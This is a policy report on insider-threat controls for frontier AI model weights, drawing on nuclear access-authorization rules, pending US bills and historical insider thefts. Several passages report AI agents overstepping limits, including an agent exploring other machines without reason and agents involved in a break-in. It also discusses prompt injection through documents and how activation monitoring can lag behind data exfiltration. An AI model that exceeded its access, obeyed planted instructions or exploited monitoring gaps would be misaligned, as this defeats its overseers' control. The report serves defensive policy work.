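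A training run can also fail at 3 a.m., when no suitable approver is awake. A rule could let the engineer on duty open a session alone, as long as the limit on outgoing data stays in place and someone reviews the recording the next day. Reviewers could have a damaged checkpoint repaired, but they couldn't bring back stolen weights, so emergency access should never include permission to raise the limit. If a developer uses emergency access every week, it probably needs more approvers on duty.

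### AI agents working under an engineer's name

AI agents now do much of this work. They write code, start experiments and read the results, often through the account of the engineer who gave them the task. As a result, more can be done through one account than when the engineer had to do all the work alone.

Companies have often given employees more access than they need, on the reasonable assumption that nobody would read it all. AI search tools weaken that assumption. In the OpenAI bugging case, according to a court filing described in a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Abdulrahman Alfozan used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. The size and complexity of OpenAI's shared code store may also have deterred some intruders in the past, but an agent can now search it for them.

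If a rule treats an agent's access as part of the engineer's, the engineer's authorization applies to whatever the agent does. But the engineer's permissions should only be the upper limit on the agent's. If each agent has its own identity, linked to the engineer's, the system can give it fewer permissions and record its actions separately. An agent that plots evaluation results only needs to read those results. Any agents it starts should get no more access than it has, and all of them should lose access when the engineer does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an agent explored other machines in its owner's part of the system without good reason, and that the company now monitors whole sessions as well as single actions.

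Agents also keep working after the engineer goes home, so a rule based on the engineer's hours would not cover that work. The developer could require a named person to be on duty overnight with the ability to stop any agent working with protected models, and could hold requests that need approval until morning.

Vetting and fitness rules don't work on an AI agent. It has no personal history for a background check to examine, it can't be drug tested, and unlike a vetted person, it has no career to lose and can't go to prison. Yet it can still do what a malicious insider does. An outsider might hide instructions in a document that the agent reads, much as a caller might deceive an employee, or the agent might misbehave because of a fault in its training.

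For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to vetting an employee is testing the model in advance. But all copies of a model share the same faults, so a weakness in one agent is probably present in every other agent running that model. Two-person control works because two employees are unlikely to be corrupt at the same time, but no one can assume this of two agents running the same model.

That leaves restricting agents and watching them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in. Software inspects a model's activations at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which review the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that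 a likely violation of a critical boundary is a false alarm.

An hour is quick for an investigation, but at one gigabyte per second, 3.6 terabytes could leave in that time, enough for the whole 2-terabyte model in the earlier example. If hardware spread a daily allowance of 10 gigabytes evenly over 24 hours, only about 0.4 gigabytes could leave in an hour. Monitoring of this kind therefore protects weights only if a strict limit on outgoing data gives people time to respond.

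### What security has cost in speed

OpenAI's response to the break-in is also the best recent evidence of how much such controls burden research. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It checked workloads one by one before letting them resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research."

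A significant number of workloads were still waiting in mid-August, according to Help Net Security. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that until the training runs met the new requirements, "people are unable to proceed with their workloads," as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and product work continued.

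A personnel rule might disrupt research more or less than this did. OpenAI was mainly restricting its models, and it was rebuilding systems in a hurry, which is usually more disruptive than designing them properly at the start. The episode suggests that checking workloads individually can delay research for weeks, which is a good reason to pre-approve common workloads before a rule takes effect.

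OpenAI's earlier restrictions on its staff are a closer comparison. In July 2025 City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that only people formally admitted to a project could see or discuss it, and that this had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but it gave no figure for the slowdown. Thiergart, who has worked with security staff at several developers, said in her talk that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US insider programs would reduce productivity too much to be practical.

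However, both describe the drawbacks of keeping ideas secret, and a rule for weights wouldn't have to stop researchers from discussing their experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be greater for algorithmic insights than for weights, because a company can't keep insights in one place.

In the November 2026 Reuters report, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone who could open its code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared store doesn't contain the weights. If so, its staff can share much of its code without being able to take the models.

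OpenAI's reply doesn't establish that the weights are safe, because an intruder may be able to reach them through researchers' tools. Three people told Reuters that employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing new models, and that the company didn't always check the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly. One person said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, which must have delayed other work. On November 2 OpenAI announced further security work, in which researchers from the security company Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defenses.

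Skipping security work to save time can also cause delays. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report, describes emails that two employees sent months before the Hugging Face break-in, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The company ended up losing weeks of training, though better monitoring might not have prevented the break-in.

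### Safety research and small teams

Even if only 2 percent of jobs are exceptions, most of them may come from a few people. Suppose 20 of the 300 researchers work on interpretability and together run 100 jobs a day. If a quarter of those jobs are exceptions, they account for 25 of the company's 30 daily exceptions. Pre-approval works well for product teams, which run the same training and evaluation programs over and over, but safety researchers are often looking for a problem that nobody has thought to test for. If each review takes until the next day, an investigation that needs ten successive reviews takes two working weeks, and some researchers will give up or choose an easier question.

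Approval requirements also burden small teams more than large ones. If getting a new program approved takes two weeks of one engineer's time, a team of four loses about 4 percent of its work for the quarter, while a team of 100 loses about 0.15 percent. When reviewers are busy, managers will also be tempted to put a product launch ahead of a safety experiment. A rule meant to reduce the danger from AI could then leave developers knowing less about how their models behave.

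Exempting safety researchers would be a mistake, because they can reach the same weights as everyone else, and a foreign intelligence service would soon learn which team had the exemption. A developer can give them priority instead. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to its secured environments first, according to Help Net Security. A rule could similarly require developers to reserve review time for safety teams and limit their wait to perhaps four hours. Two reviewers who understand interpretability would cost little at a company with 300 researchers. A central engineering team could also prepare small teams' programs for approval, so that a group of four doesn't have to spare an engineer.

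Enclaves could give some safety researchers more access than they have now. A developer that won't give outsiders direct access to its weights might let them run approved code on the weights and take away the results. The rule wouldn't affect academics who work with open-weight models.

A small company that trains a frontier model would find the rules harder to follow, because it would need approvers at all hours despite having few employees. It could rent an enclave from a cloud provider, but the provider's administrators would then need vetting too. A government might reasonably help with the cost, but it shouldn't exempt the company, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whether its developer has 50 employees or 3,000.

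None of this fully restores the freedom to try something on a whim. A researcher who has to explain an experiment before running it will drop some of the odder ideas, and nobody can count the discoveries lost that way. A developer could at least compare how many experiments its safety teams run on frontier models before and after it introduces an enclave. If the number falls sharply, the developer should add reviewers or approve more programs before concluding that the researchers have adapted.

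## Making the rules mandatory

A frontier developer could adopt strict access rules and drop them as soon as a rival pulled ahead. A nuclear plant's operator can't do that, because it needs a license to run the reactor and must vet its staff to keep that license. No American law makes an AI developer's permission to operate depend on vetting its staff. Several bills would move toward such a requirement, but most of them would have companies describe their personnel security without specifying what it must include.

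### How the nuclear duty binds an operator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a federal license to operate a reactor or to hold plutonium or enriched uranium. It also lets the NRC write rules for license holders, so the agency didn't need a new statute when it required plants in 1991 to run access authorization programs.

Section 73.56 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the program's objective as "high assurance" that the people it covers are trustworthy and reliable. The phrase doesn't correspond to a number, and an inspector couldn't enforce much with it alone. In 2016 the commissioners told their staff that it meant the same as "reasonable assurance," the milder-sounding standard in nuclear safety law.

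The operator's physical security plan spells out the duty in detail. Existing plants had to implement section 73.56 by revising this plan, which the NRC must approve. The operator can later change the plan without NRC approval only if the change doesn't make the plan less effective. Much of the detail comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, whose guidance on access programs is reviewed and endorsed by the NRC. The guidance binds only operators that write it into their plans. An operator that uses another method has to show that it satisfies the rule.

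Suppose an operator stops calling applicants' former employers. That breaks both the regulation and the operator's own plan, so an inspector doesn't have to argue about what "high assurance" means. The NRC can order the operator to resume the calls, fine it and, in an extreme case, suspend its license.

A new nuclear plant must have its access authorization program working before fuel arrives in the protected area. The equivalent deadline for AI would be the start of a training run, because the first checkpoints already contain valuable weights. A rule that took effect at release would come months too late.

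The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* describes a proposed shift from prescriptive requirements to a "performance-based framework," which would leave more of the detail to operators. That may suit an agency that has inspected the same kind of program for decades. A new AI regulator would have no earlier plans to compare with a developer's proposal, so it would probably need to prescribe more at first.

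### What is missing for AI

The federal government does not license frontier models and sets no binding standard for the people who handle them. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, set up a voluntary framework. Developers can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model," and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

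This disclaimer limits only how agencies may read one section of the order, so it doesn't stop Congress from creating a license. It covers the development, publication, release and distribution of models, but doesn't mention who may handle their weights. An agency that wanted to impose vetting would still need authority from a statute, and the order doesn't identify one. The order mentions insider risk only in the conditions for giving the government access to a developer's models. A federal employee testing a model could therefore face insider-risk requirements that don't apply to the engineer who trained it.

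The order offers a useful way to define which models a rule covers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The draft SL5 Standard would let a developer avoid the rule by declaring its own models too weak to count. A mandatory version of the order would prevent that, but it would need other tests too, because a model could be mediocre at hacking and still help someone make a biological weapon.

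AI also lacks security plans approved by a regulator and guidance endorsed by one. RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft could be a starting point for the guidance. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly have proposed that the NSA write some, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and proposes a government scale of AI hazards, modeled partly on the Department of Energy's nuclear categories, with required safeguards at each level. Such a standard could sensibly include vetting, but developers would have to follow it only if Congress or a contract required it.

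### Who each route would reach

A government could impose access rules in six main ways:

| Route | Who it reaches | What it could require |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI license | Anyone who trains or holds covered weights | All the measures in the nuclear rules, before work starts |
| Stand-alone statute | Anyone Congress names | The same measures, usually enforced after a violation |
| Defense procurement | Companies that want Pentagon business | Whatever the contract specifies |
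| Export controls | Anyone who gives foreign persons controlled technology | Licenses and conditions for foreign staff |
| State law | Developers that do business in the state | Most of the measures, but with less help from federal agencies |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | The code's own security measures |

A license and a stand-alone statute could impose the same duties, but a license requires the developer to satisfy the regulator first. This matters because a fine after a theft doesn't bring the weights back. Licensing can also cause delays. If the regulator took six months to approve a security plan, a developer might have thousands of chips sitting idle, and large companies with compliance departments would cope better than new ones.

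Nuclear licensing also controls whom the holder may give the material to. An AI developer, by contrast, can lawfully publish its weights for most of the world to download, and some do. If a personnel rule left this unchanged, a company could not show an unvetted engineer a file that its directors were free to post online. Trade-secret law has a similar feature, since it lets an owner publish what an employee may not take. But the personnel rule would protect the public only for as long as the developer wanted to keep the model secret.

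### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is a stand-alone statute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The requirements would apply to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A cloud company that only stored a developer's weights wouldn't meet these criteria.

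Each framework would have to cover "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights," and the developer would have to report theft of weights as an incident. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan doesn't mention personnel vetting. The Under Secretary might still require background checks on the grounds that weights can get out through employees. A developer could object that a credit check isn't cybersecurity, and since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Adding "including personnel security" to the bill would avoid this dispute.

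The bill's standard for the largest developers also differs from the nuclear one. Independent organizations would assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that its model's benefits outweighed the remaining risk. A developer with a very useful model could argue that the benefits justified being somewhat less strict about staff, whereas a nuclear operator can't use the amount of electricity its plant generates to justify keeping an unreliable guard.

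Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported, citing Politico, that Trahan was revising the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

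The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and bills that haven't passed by then expire. The sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will control both chambers, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

Anthropic's own draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model, and would require developers to test their models and obtain independent evaluations, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The reported provisions don't include staff vetting.

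### Pentagon contracts

The bill that deals most directly with personnel is S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on September 29, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it would cover companies that have or want Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that did. In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers, so the $100 million threshold is low enough to include contracts of that size.

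These contractors would have to report their policies on personnel vetting, insider threats, access controls and the theft of weights, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would also have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute risk to national security. But the reporting duty wouldn't set a minimum standard. A contractor could accurately report that it checks only identity and past employment, and the Pentagon would have to decide whether to buy from it anyway. The reports would still be useful, because officials could compare companies and learn what minimum is reasonable.

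S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. It was still a proposal in mid-October, and no vote has been reported since. Gillibrand's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), went to the same committee in June. That bill's definition of an incident includes attempts by a foreign adversary to obtain sensitive AI information through insiders or "compromised personnel," even if no theft follows. This is sensible because a failed recruitment attempt at one company may be the only warning the others get.

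Representative Ronny Jackson proposed something milder in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to issue guidance on insider threats at AI contractors, including which jobs need stricter security and how to vet the people in them. Contractors would not have to adopt any of it. Jackson offered the amendment to the annual defense bill, but that doesn't show that the House accepted it. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The final bill was still pending on December 1, and most of the reported AI bargaining over it concerned chip exports.

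Voluntary guidance could still become binding. NRC guidance is voluntary until an operator puts it in an approved plan. If the Pentagon issued guidance on vetting and later made it a contract term, it would reproduce part of the nuclear arrangement without creating a license.

Procurement rules don't bind a developer that has no Pentagon contracts. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, according to CNA, so such rules could miss one of the leading developers. Others might turn down a $200 million contract if the rules applied to their whole research staff.

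### Export controls, state laws and the EU code

Export controls already apply to some technology that companies share with foreign employees. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a control for the weights of the most capable closed models, but four months later it announced that it would rescind the rule. A new control could require a license before foreign staff handle weights, with vetting and monitoring as conditions. It couldn't impose those conditions on American staff, who can also steal the weights. The department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 also showed how disruptive this power can be when officials use it in a hurry.

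California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't require a developer to promise background checks, but one that promises them for everyone with access can't stop without disclosing it. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so an employee could steal a model without the developer having to report the theft as one.

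As amended, New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither state requires background checks, behavioral observation or two-person control.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would prevent states from imposing new duties concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. A state law on vetting might survive because it isn't obviously any of those, though a developer would surely argue otherwise. Trahan's revised version would override only state laws that are less strict, according to Lau and colleagues.

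The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most specific commitment on vetting. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models, and those that sign agree to run background checks on staff and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or could reasonably gain that ability. The checks also cover people with access to the systems that control access, so they include storage administrators who never open a model.

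The code doesn't specify what a background check must contain or when to repeat it, and it lets a company substitute another measure that achieves the same purpose. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for these models whether or not a developer signs. Signing is a convenient way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

A developer with staff in Europe must also follow EU data protection law, which generally bars private employers from processing criminal records without specific legal authority. A promise in a voluntary code may not provide that authority. The company might therefore be able to search court records for an engineer in San Francisco but not for a colleague in Paris with access to the same model weights.

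### Limits on what a rule can demand

#### Records and privacy

Nuclear operators get FBI records under a 1986 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal AI rule would need a similar provision. A state could instead use a 1972 federal law that lets states obtain FBI checks for certain jobs and licenses if they pass a statute that the Attorney General approves. The results would go to a state agency, which would have to decide what to tell the developer.

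The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers private background checks as well as credit reports. Before a developer pays a screening firm to investigate an applicant, it must tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission. Before it rejects someone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. These duties fit well with the nuclear rules on consent and correcting errors. A shared register of people who had lost access would raise more legal difficulties. An organization that ran one for several developers might count as a consumer reporting agency, with duties to correct disputed entries. Competitors that share such a list also risk antitrust claims, so a statute should expressly authorize the register and set its limits.

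California restricts employers' use of credit reports, except for jobs with access to trade secrets and for checks the law requires. It also makes most employers wait until after a job offer to ask about convictions, unless the law requires the check. A binding rule requiring the nuclear checks would therefore remove some obstacles that a developer faces if it adopts them on its own.

#### NASA v. Nelson

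The Supreme Court considered background checks on researchers in *NASA v. Nelson* (2011). NASA had begun requiring them for contract employees at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for the agency. The 28 people who sued included scientists and engineers, some of whom had worked there for many years. They objected to a question about treatment or counseling for recent drug use, and to a form on which their references were to report any reason to doubt their honesty and any adverse information about matters such as finances and mental stability.

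No justice dissented from the ruling for NASA. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some interest in keeping personal information private. It found the questions reasonable and related to the job, and it didn't require NASA to prove that they were strictly necessary. It also found that the Privacy Act, which limits what federal agencies may disclose, gave the employees enough protection.

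*Nelson* would help a government lawyer defend a vetting rule, since the plaintiffs had much in common with AI researchers. But the Court stressed that the government was managing its own operations, which it distinguished from regulating or licensing people. The case therefore supports a vetting condition in a Pentagon contract more strongly than a rule for every frontier developer. Courts might well uphold the broader rule too, given the harm that stolen weights could do, but its drafter should keep the vetting questions closely related to access. The Privacy Act doesn't bind private companies, so the rule also needs its own confidentiality duty. Section 73.56, for example, generally prohibits operators from disclosing a worker's file without signed consent.

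#### Citizenship

Federal immigration law forbids most employers to hire or fire on the basis of citizenship status. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many green card holders, but not people on temporary work visas. The law makes an exception if a statute, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the discrimination. A developer could therefore break the law if it chose to bar green card holders from weight access and dismissed them or refused to hire them as a result. It could lawfully do the same if a federal rule required it.

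Companies sometimes misjudge what the law requires. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had demanded unnecessary documents from green card holders while checking its compliance with export rules. A vague rule about "foreign risk" would make similar mistakes more likely. States have less freedom than the federal government to restrict noncitizens' employment, because courts usually strike down state laws that keep green card holders out of ordinary private jobs.

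### Costs, appeals and people who lose access

Nuclear operators pay for their own programs, and industry fees cover most of the NRC's budget. The Pentagon, by contrast, pays for contractors' security clearance investigations. If a thorough investigation costs $6,000, the hypothetical developer with 340 people who could take its weights would spend about $2 million to check them all. Developers can afford that, since it is 0.2 percent of the $1 billion in spending that would bring a company under the FRONTIER Act's framework duties. The government should pay for any intelligence checks, because a company billed for each one might ask for too few.

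A nuclear worker who loses access can ask for a review by the operator's own managers. Defense contracting offers a better precedent for AI. *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) concerned an aeronautical engineer who lost his clearance, and with it his job as general manager of a defense company, because of statements from people he never got to question. The Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorized such a procedure. The government then created hearings for contractors' employees, which administrative judges now conduct at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. An AI rule could also use administrative judges with clearances, who could examine intelligence that the developer's managers aren't allowed to see.

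Losing access doesn't legally mean losing a job, but it often will in practice. An administrator whose only work is managing encryption keys has nothing to do without access, and an American employer can usually dismiss people without giving a reason. Researchers on H-1B visas, a common work visa for skilled foreigners, generally have up to 60 days after being fired to find another employer, change their status or leave the country. An appeal that takes six months would come too late to help them, even if they won. Keeping them employed during the appeal would prevent most of this harm without restoring their access to the weights.

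### A model clause

A statute could put the main duties in a few paragraphs and leave the details to security plans and guidance:

1. No company may train or hold a designated model without a plan, approved by the regulator, for controlling access to its weights. The regulator designates models by what they can do. A plan takes effect provisionally if the regulator hasn't answered within 60 days. Lawfully published weights are exempt.
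2. The plan must provide high assurance that no one acting alone can remove the weights from protected storage or alter a stored copy. It must provide the same assurance that anyone who could do so alone, by giving orders or with unvetted help is trustworthy and reliable.
3. Before granting such access, the company must check the person's identity, employment, finances, criminal record and foreign ties. The regulator must supply FBI records. The company may not grant or refuse access because of citizenship alone.
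4. Two qualified people must approve any release of weights or keys and any change to the approval system. Anyone on duty may stop a transfer.
5. A manager must renew each person's access every 31 days. A person's authorization is the upper limit on what their AI agents may do.
6. If a company withdraws access for cause, it must give reasons and continue the person's employment and pay until an independent panel decides, within 45 days. The person has no access in the meantime.
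7. No company may withdraw access because someone raised a safety concern. If the person recently raised one, the company must prove another reason.
8. The company pays for its checks and may use the results only to decide on access. The government pays for intelligence checks and the panel.

The first paragraph in effect creates a license. It applies to anyone who holds the weights, including a cloud provider that didn't train the model. The 60-day limit keeps a slow regulator from stopping research. It also means a poor plan could take effect by default, but the two-person requirement in paragraph 4 would still apply.

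Paragraph 2 uses the vague term "high assurance" because the approved plan can supply the detail and change as technology does. The paragraph covers people based on what they can do, so it includes executives who can order an exception. Researchers whose tools keep the weights inside a weight enclave can skip the strictest checks, though many developers would need a transition period of a year or two to move research into such enclaves.

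The list of checks includes foreign ties, which the nuclear rule omits. The sentence on citizenship is worded so that employers cannot cite a legal requirement as an excuse for discrimination. A government that wanted only citizens to manage encryption keys would have to state that exception openly and defend it.

The clause puts two-person approval in the statute so that a company can't negotiate it away in its plan. It covers only a few actions, so ordinary experiments don't need a second signature. One person may stop a transfer because a mistaken stop is easy to reverse. The 31-day renewal copies the nuclear rule for vital-area access lists. The sentence on AI agents keeps engineers from using software to get around their own limits.

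The 45-day limit on appeals would be demanding for a panel that has to examine classified evidence. A longer limit would leave a company paying someone who can't do their job, and would tempt it to settle the matter by offering the person money to leave. If the panel upholds the withdrawal, the company can move the person to other work or dismiss them. The clause doesn't guarantee anyone a job, because the government's interest is in who can reach the weights.

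Paragraph 7 would be less necessary if Congress had passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The company has to prove why it acted because it holds nearly all the relevant evidence.

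The restriction on using vetting results extends the nuclear rules' limit on the use of FBI records to the whole vetting file. Engineers are also more likely to disclose their debts if no manager can bring them up at a pay review.

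## Judging whether the rules work

A developer could fully comply with a law like the model clause and still lose its weights. A regulator can check fairly easily whether the developer follows its approved plan, but would find it much harder to determine whether the plan would stop an insider. Most of the nuclear evidence on that question comes from a few well-documented failures.

### Audits and inspections

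Under section 73.56(n) of the Code of Federal Regulations, the operator of a nuclear power plant must audit its whole access authorization program about every 24 months. It must audit contractors about every 12 months if their staff work off site or without the operator's daily supervision, such as a firm that checks applicants' past employment. Its contracts with these firms must let it audit them at any time without warning and take away copies of their documents. Between audits, the operator decides whether to review the program or contractors more often, based on the number and seriousness of the problems it has found.

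The auditors must be independent of the people who run the program, and at least one of them must have practical experience with such programs. They must identify the cause of each problem in a report to senior management. Operators may share an audit of a contractor they all use, which would suit AI developers that hire the same screening firm. Companies that hold certain other radioactive materials must review their access programs at least once a year, rather than every two years, according to FindLaw's *Access authorization program review*.

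The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also sends its own inspectors and evaluates force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack team tries to reach vital equipment. It drew on both when it revised its rules, according to its *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009).

In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed lengthening the intervals between audits to 36 months for operators' own programs and 24 months for contractors. It argues that its inspections would still catch a weak program. That depends on having enough good inspectors, and FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency is losing staff faster than usual. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks."

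Even 24 months between audits would be too long for an AI developer, which can replace its storage system in one month. The content of the audits is a bigger problem. Section 73.56(n) requires audits to focus on the program's effectiveness but provides no way to measure it. In practice, an auditor can confirm that the operator called every former employer and finished every psychological test on time, but these checks would not detect a spy whose file was complete.

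### Cases in which the controls failed

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch institute in Podolsk, south of Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, suitable for weapons. He had worked there for more than 25 years, and his job included weighing and accounting for the uranium, according to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*. He explained his method in a 1996 interview, Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov* (the title gets his first name wrong). When his colleagues went out to smoke, he would pour some uranium into a small vial that held about 60 grams, and later carry it home in his bag. The institute's accounts allowed for losing about 3 percent of the material as spills and residue. Smirnov worked neatly, lost less than that, and kept some of the difference.

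Staff at Luch were supposed to account for every gram. This control failed because Smirnov, the thief, kept the accounts, and the allowance for losses was larger than the amount he stole. The institute had no radiation detectors at its exits, and nobody searched bags. Smirnov stopped on his own after three and a half months, when he had taken more than the 1,200 grams stolen by thieves in a newspaper story he had read. He hoped to earn about $500 and buy a refrigerator. Police caught him at the railway station because he had stopped to greet some neighbors the police suspected of stealing batteries.

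An AI developer's limit on outgoing data resembles the allowance for losses at Luch. A thief who knows the limit can stay below it, and an administrator who also keeps the transfer log is in much the same position as Smirnov.

The sabotage at Doel 4, a Belgian reactor near Antwerp, was faster. On August 5, 2014, someone opened a valve and drained about 65,000 liters of the steam turbine's lubricating oil. The turbine overheated and shut down, and the reactor stayed offline for more than four months. Estimates of the damage exceed $100 million. The turbine is outside the nuclear part of the plant, and no radiation escaped.

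Only people with authorized access could enter that part of Doel, so the saboteur had almost certainly passed the plant's checks. The access system could narrow the list of suspects, but it couldn't show who had turned the valve. There is no public record of a conviction. The operator reportedly responded with more cameras and a ban on entering certain areas alone. A developer whose administrators share an account, or whose machine-room records show only who entered, would have the same trouble identifying a thief.

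*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, carrying supplies and doing maintenance with unescorted access. While there, he called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none of those union members reported him. In March 2010 the authorities in Yemen arrested him over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda, and he allegedly shot a guard while trying to escape.

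Mobley isn't known to have harmed any of the plants. He didn't have access to the vital areas, so one control limited what he could have done even though another failed. His coworkers may have taken the remarks as jokes, or may not have wanted to get a union member fired. Training can teach people what to report, but it has much less effect on whether they want to report it.

The Personnel Reliability Program, which covers the US Air Force's missile crews, also relies on people to report one another. In January 2014, investigators looking into drug possession by Air Force officers found that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were texting each other the answers to a monthly exam. By the end of the month, the Air Force had identified 92 officers, roughly half of the base's launch officers, who had cheated or known about the cheating. Many could probably have passed honestly.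 The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers believed they needed 100.

In another case, the Air Force disciplined 14 of the troops who guard missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming after an investigation into LSD and other drugs. The investigation became public in 2016, and the Associated Press reported two years later that a careless social media post had exposed the group. Routine urine tests hadn't caught the LSD use because the Pentagon had dropped that drug from its standard test in 2006 after years of almost no positive results. Prosecutors didn't accuse the airmen of using drugs on duty.

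No one stole or damaged a weapon in either Air Force case. But at Malmstrom, so many people shared the secret that anyone who reported it would have had to turn in half their colleagues. An AI company could have the same problem with a shortcut that everyone uses, such as keeping a checkpoint on an unapproved server because the approved one is slow.

### What Bunn and Sagan recommend

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security at Harvard and Stanford, also collected cases from banks, armies and intelligence agencies. Much of their advice amounts to not trusting any single control, even one that works well in a demonstration. They cite a study in which testers defeated all 120 types of tamper-indicating seal they examined, all in common use. The testers took about five minutes on average, with materials from a hardware store, and left no signs that the usual inspection would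 catch.

Staff can also disable a good control for convenience. Bunn visited a Russian institute where people leaving the vault walked through an American radiation monitor and then a less sensitive Russian one. Every Thursday, medical isotope processing in the building next door set off the American monitor, so the institute switched it off that day. Any employee who wanted to steal material knew when the monitor would be off. A developer that lifts its limit on outgoing data whenever it ships a model would make the same mistake, because the whole staff knows the launch date.

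Bunn and Sagan also warn against assuming that insiders act alone. Conspiracies of several insiders made up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database of thefts and attacks at guarded sites. In 1998 a group at a large Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, none rated such a conspiracy as highly credible.

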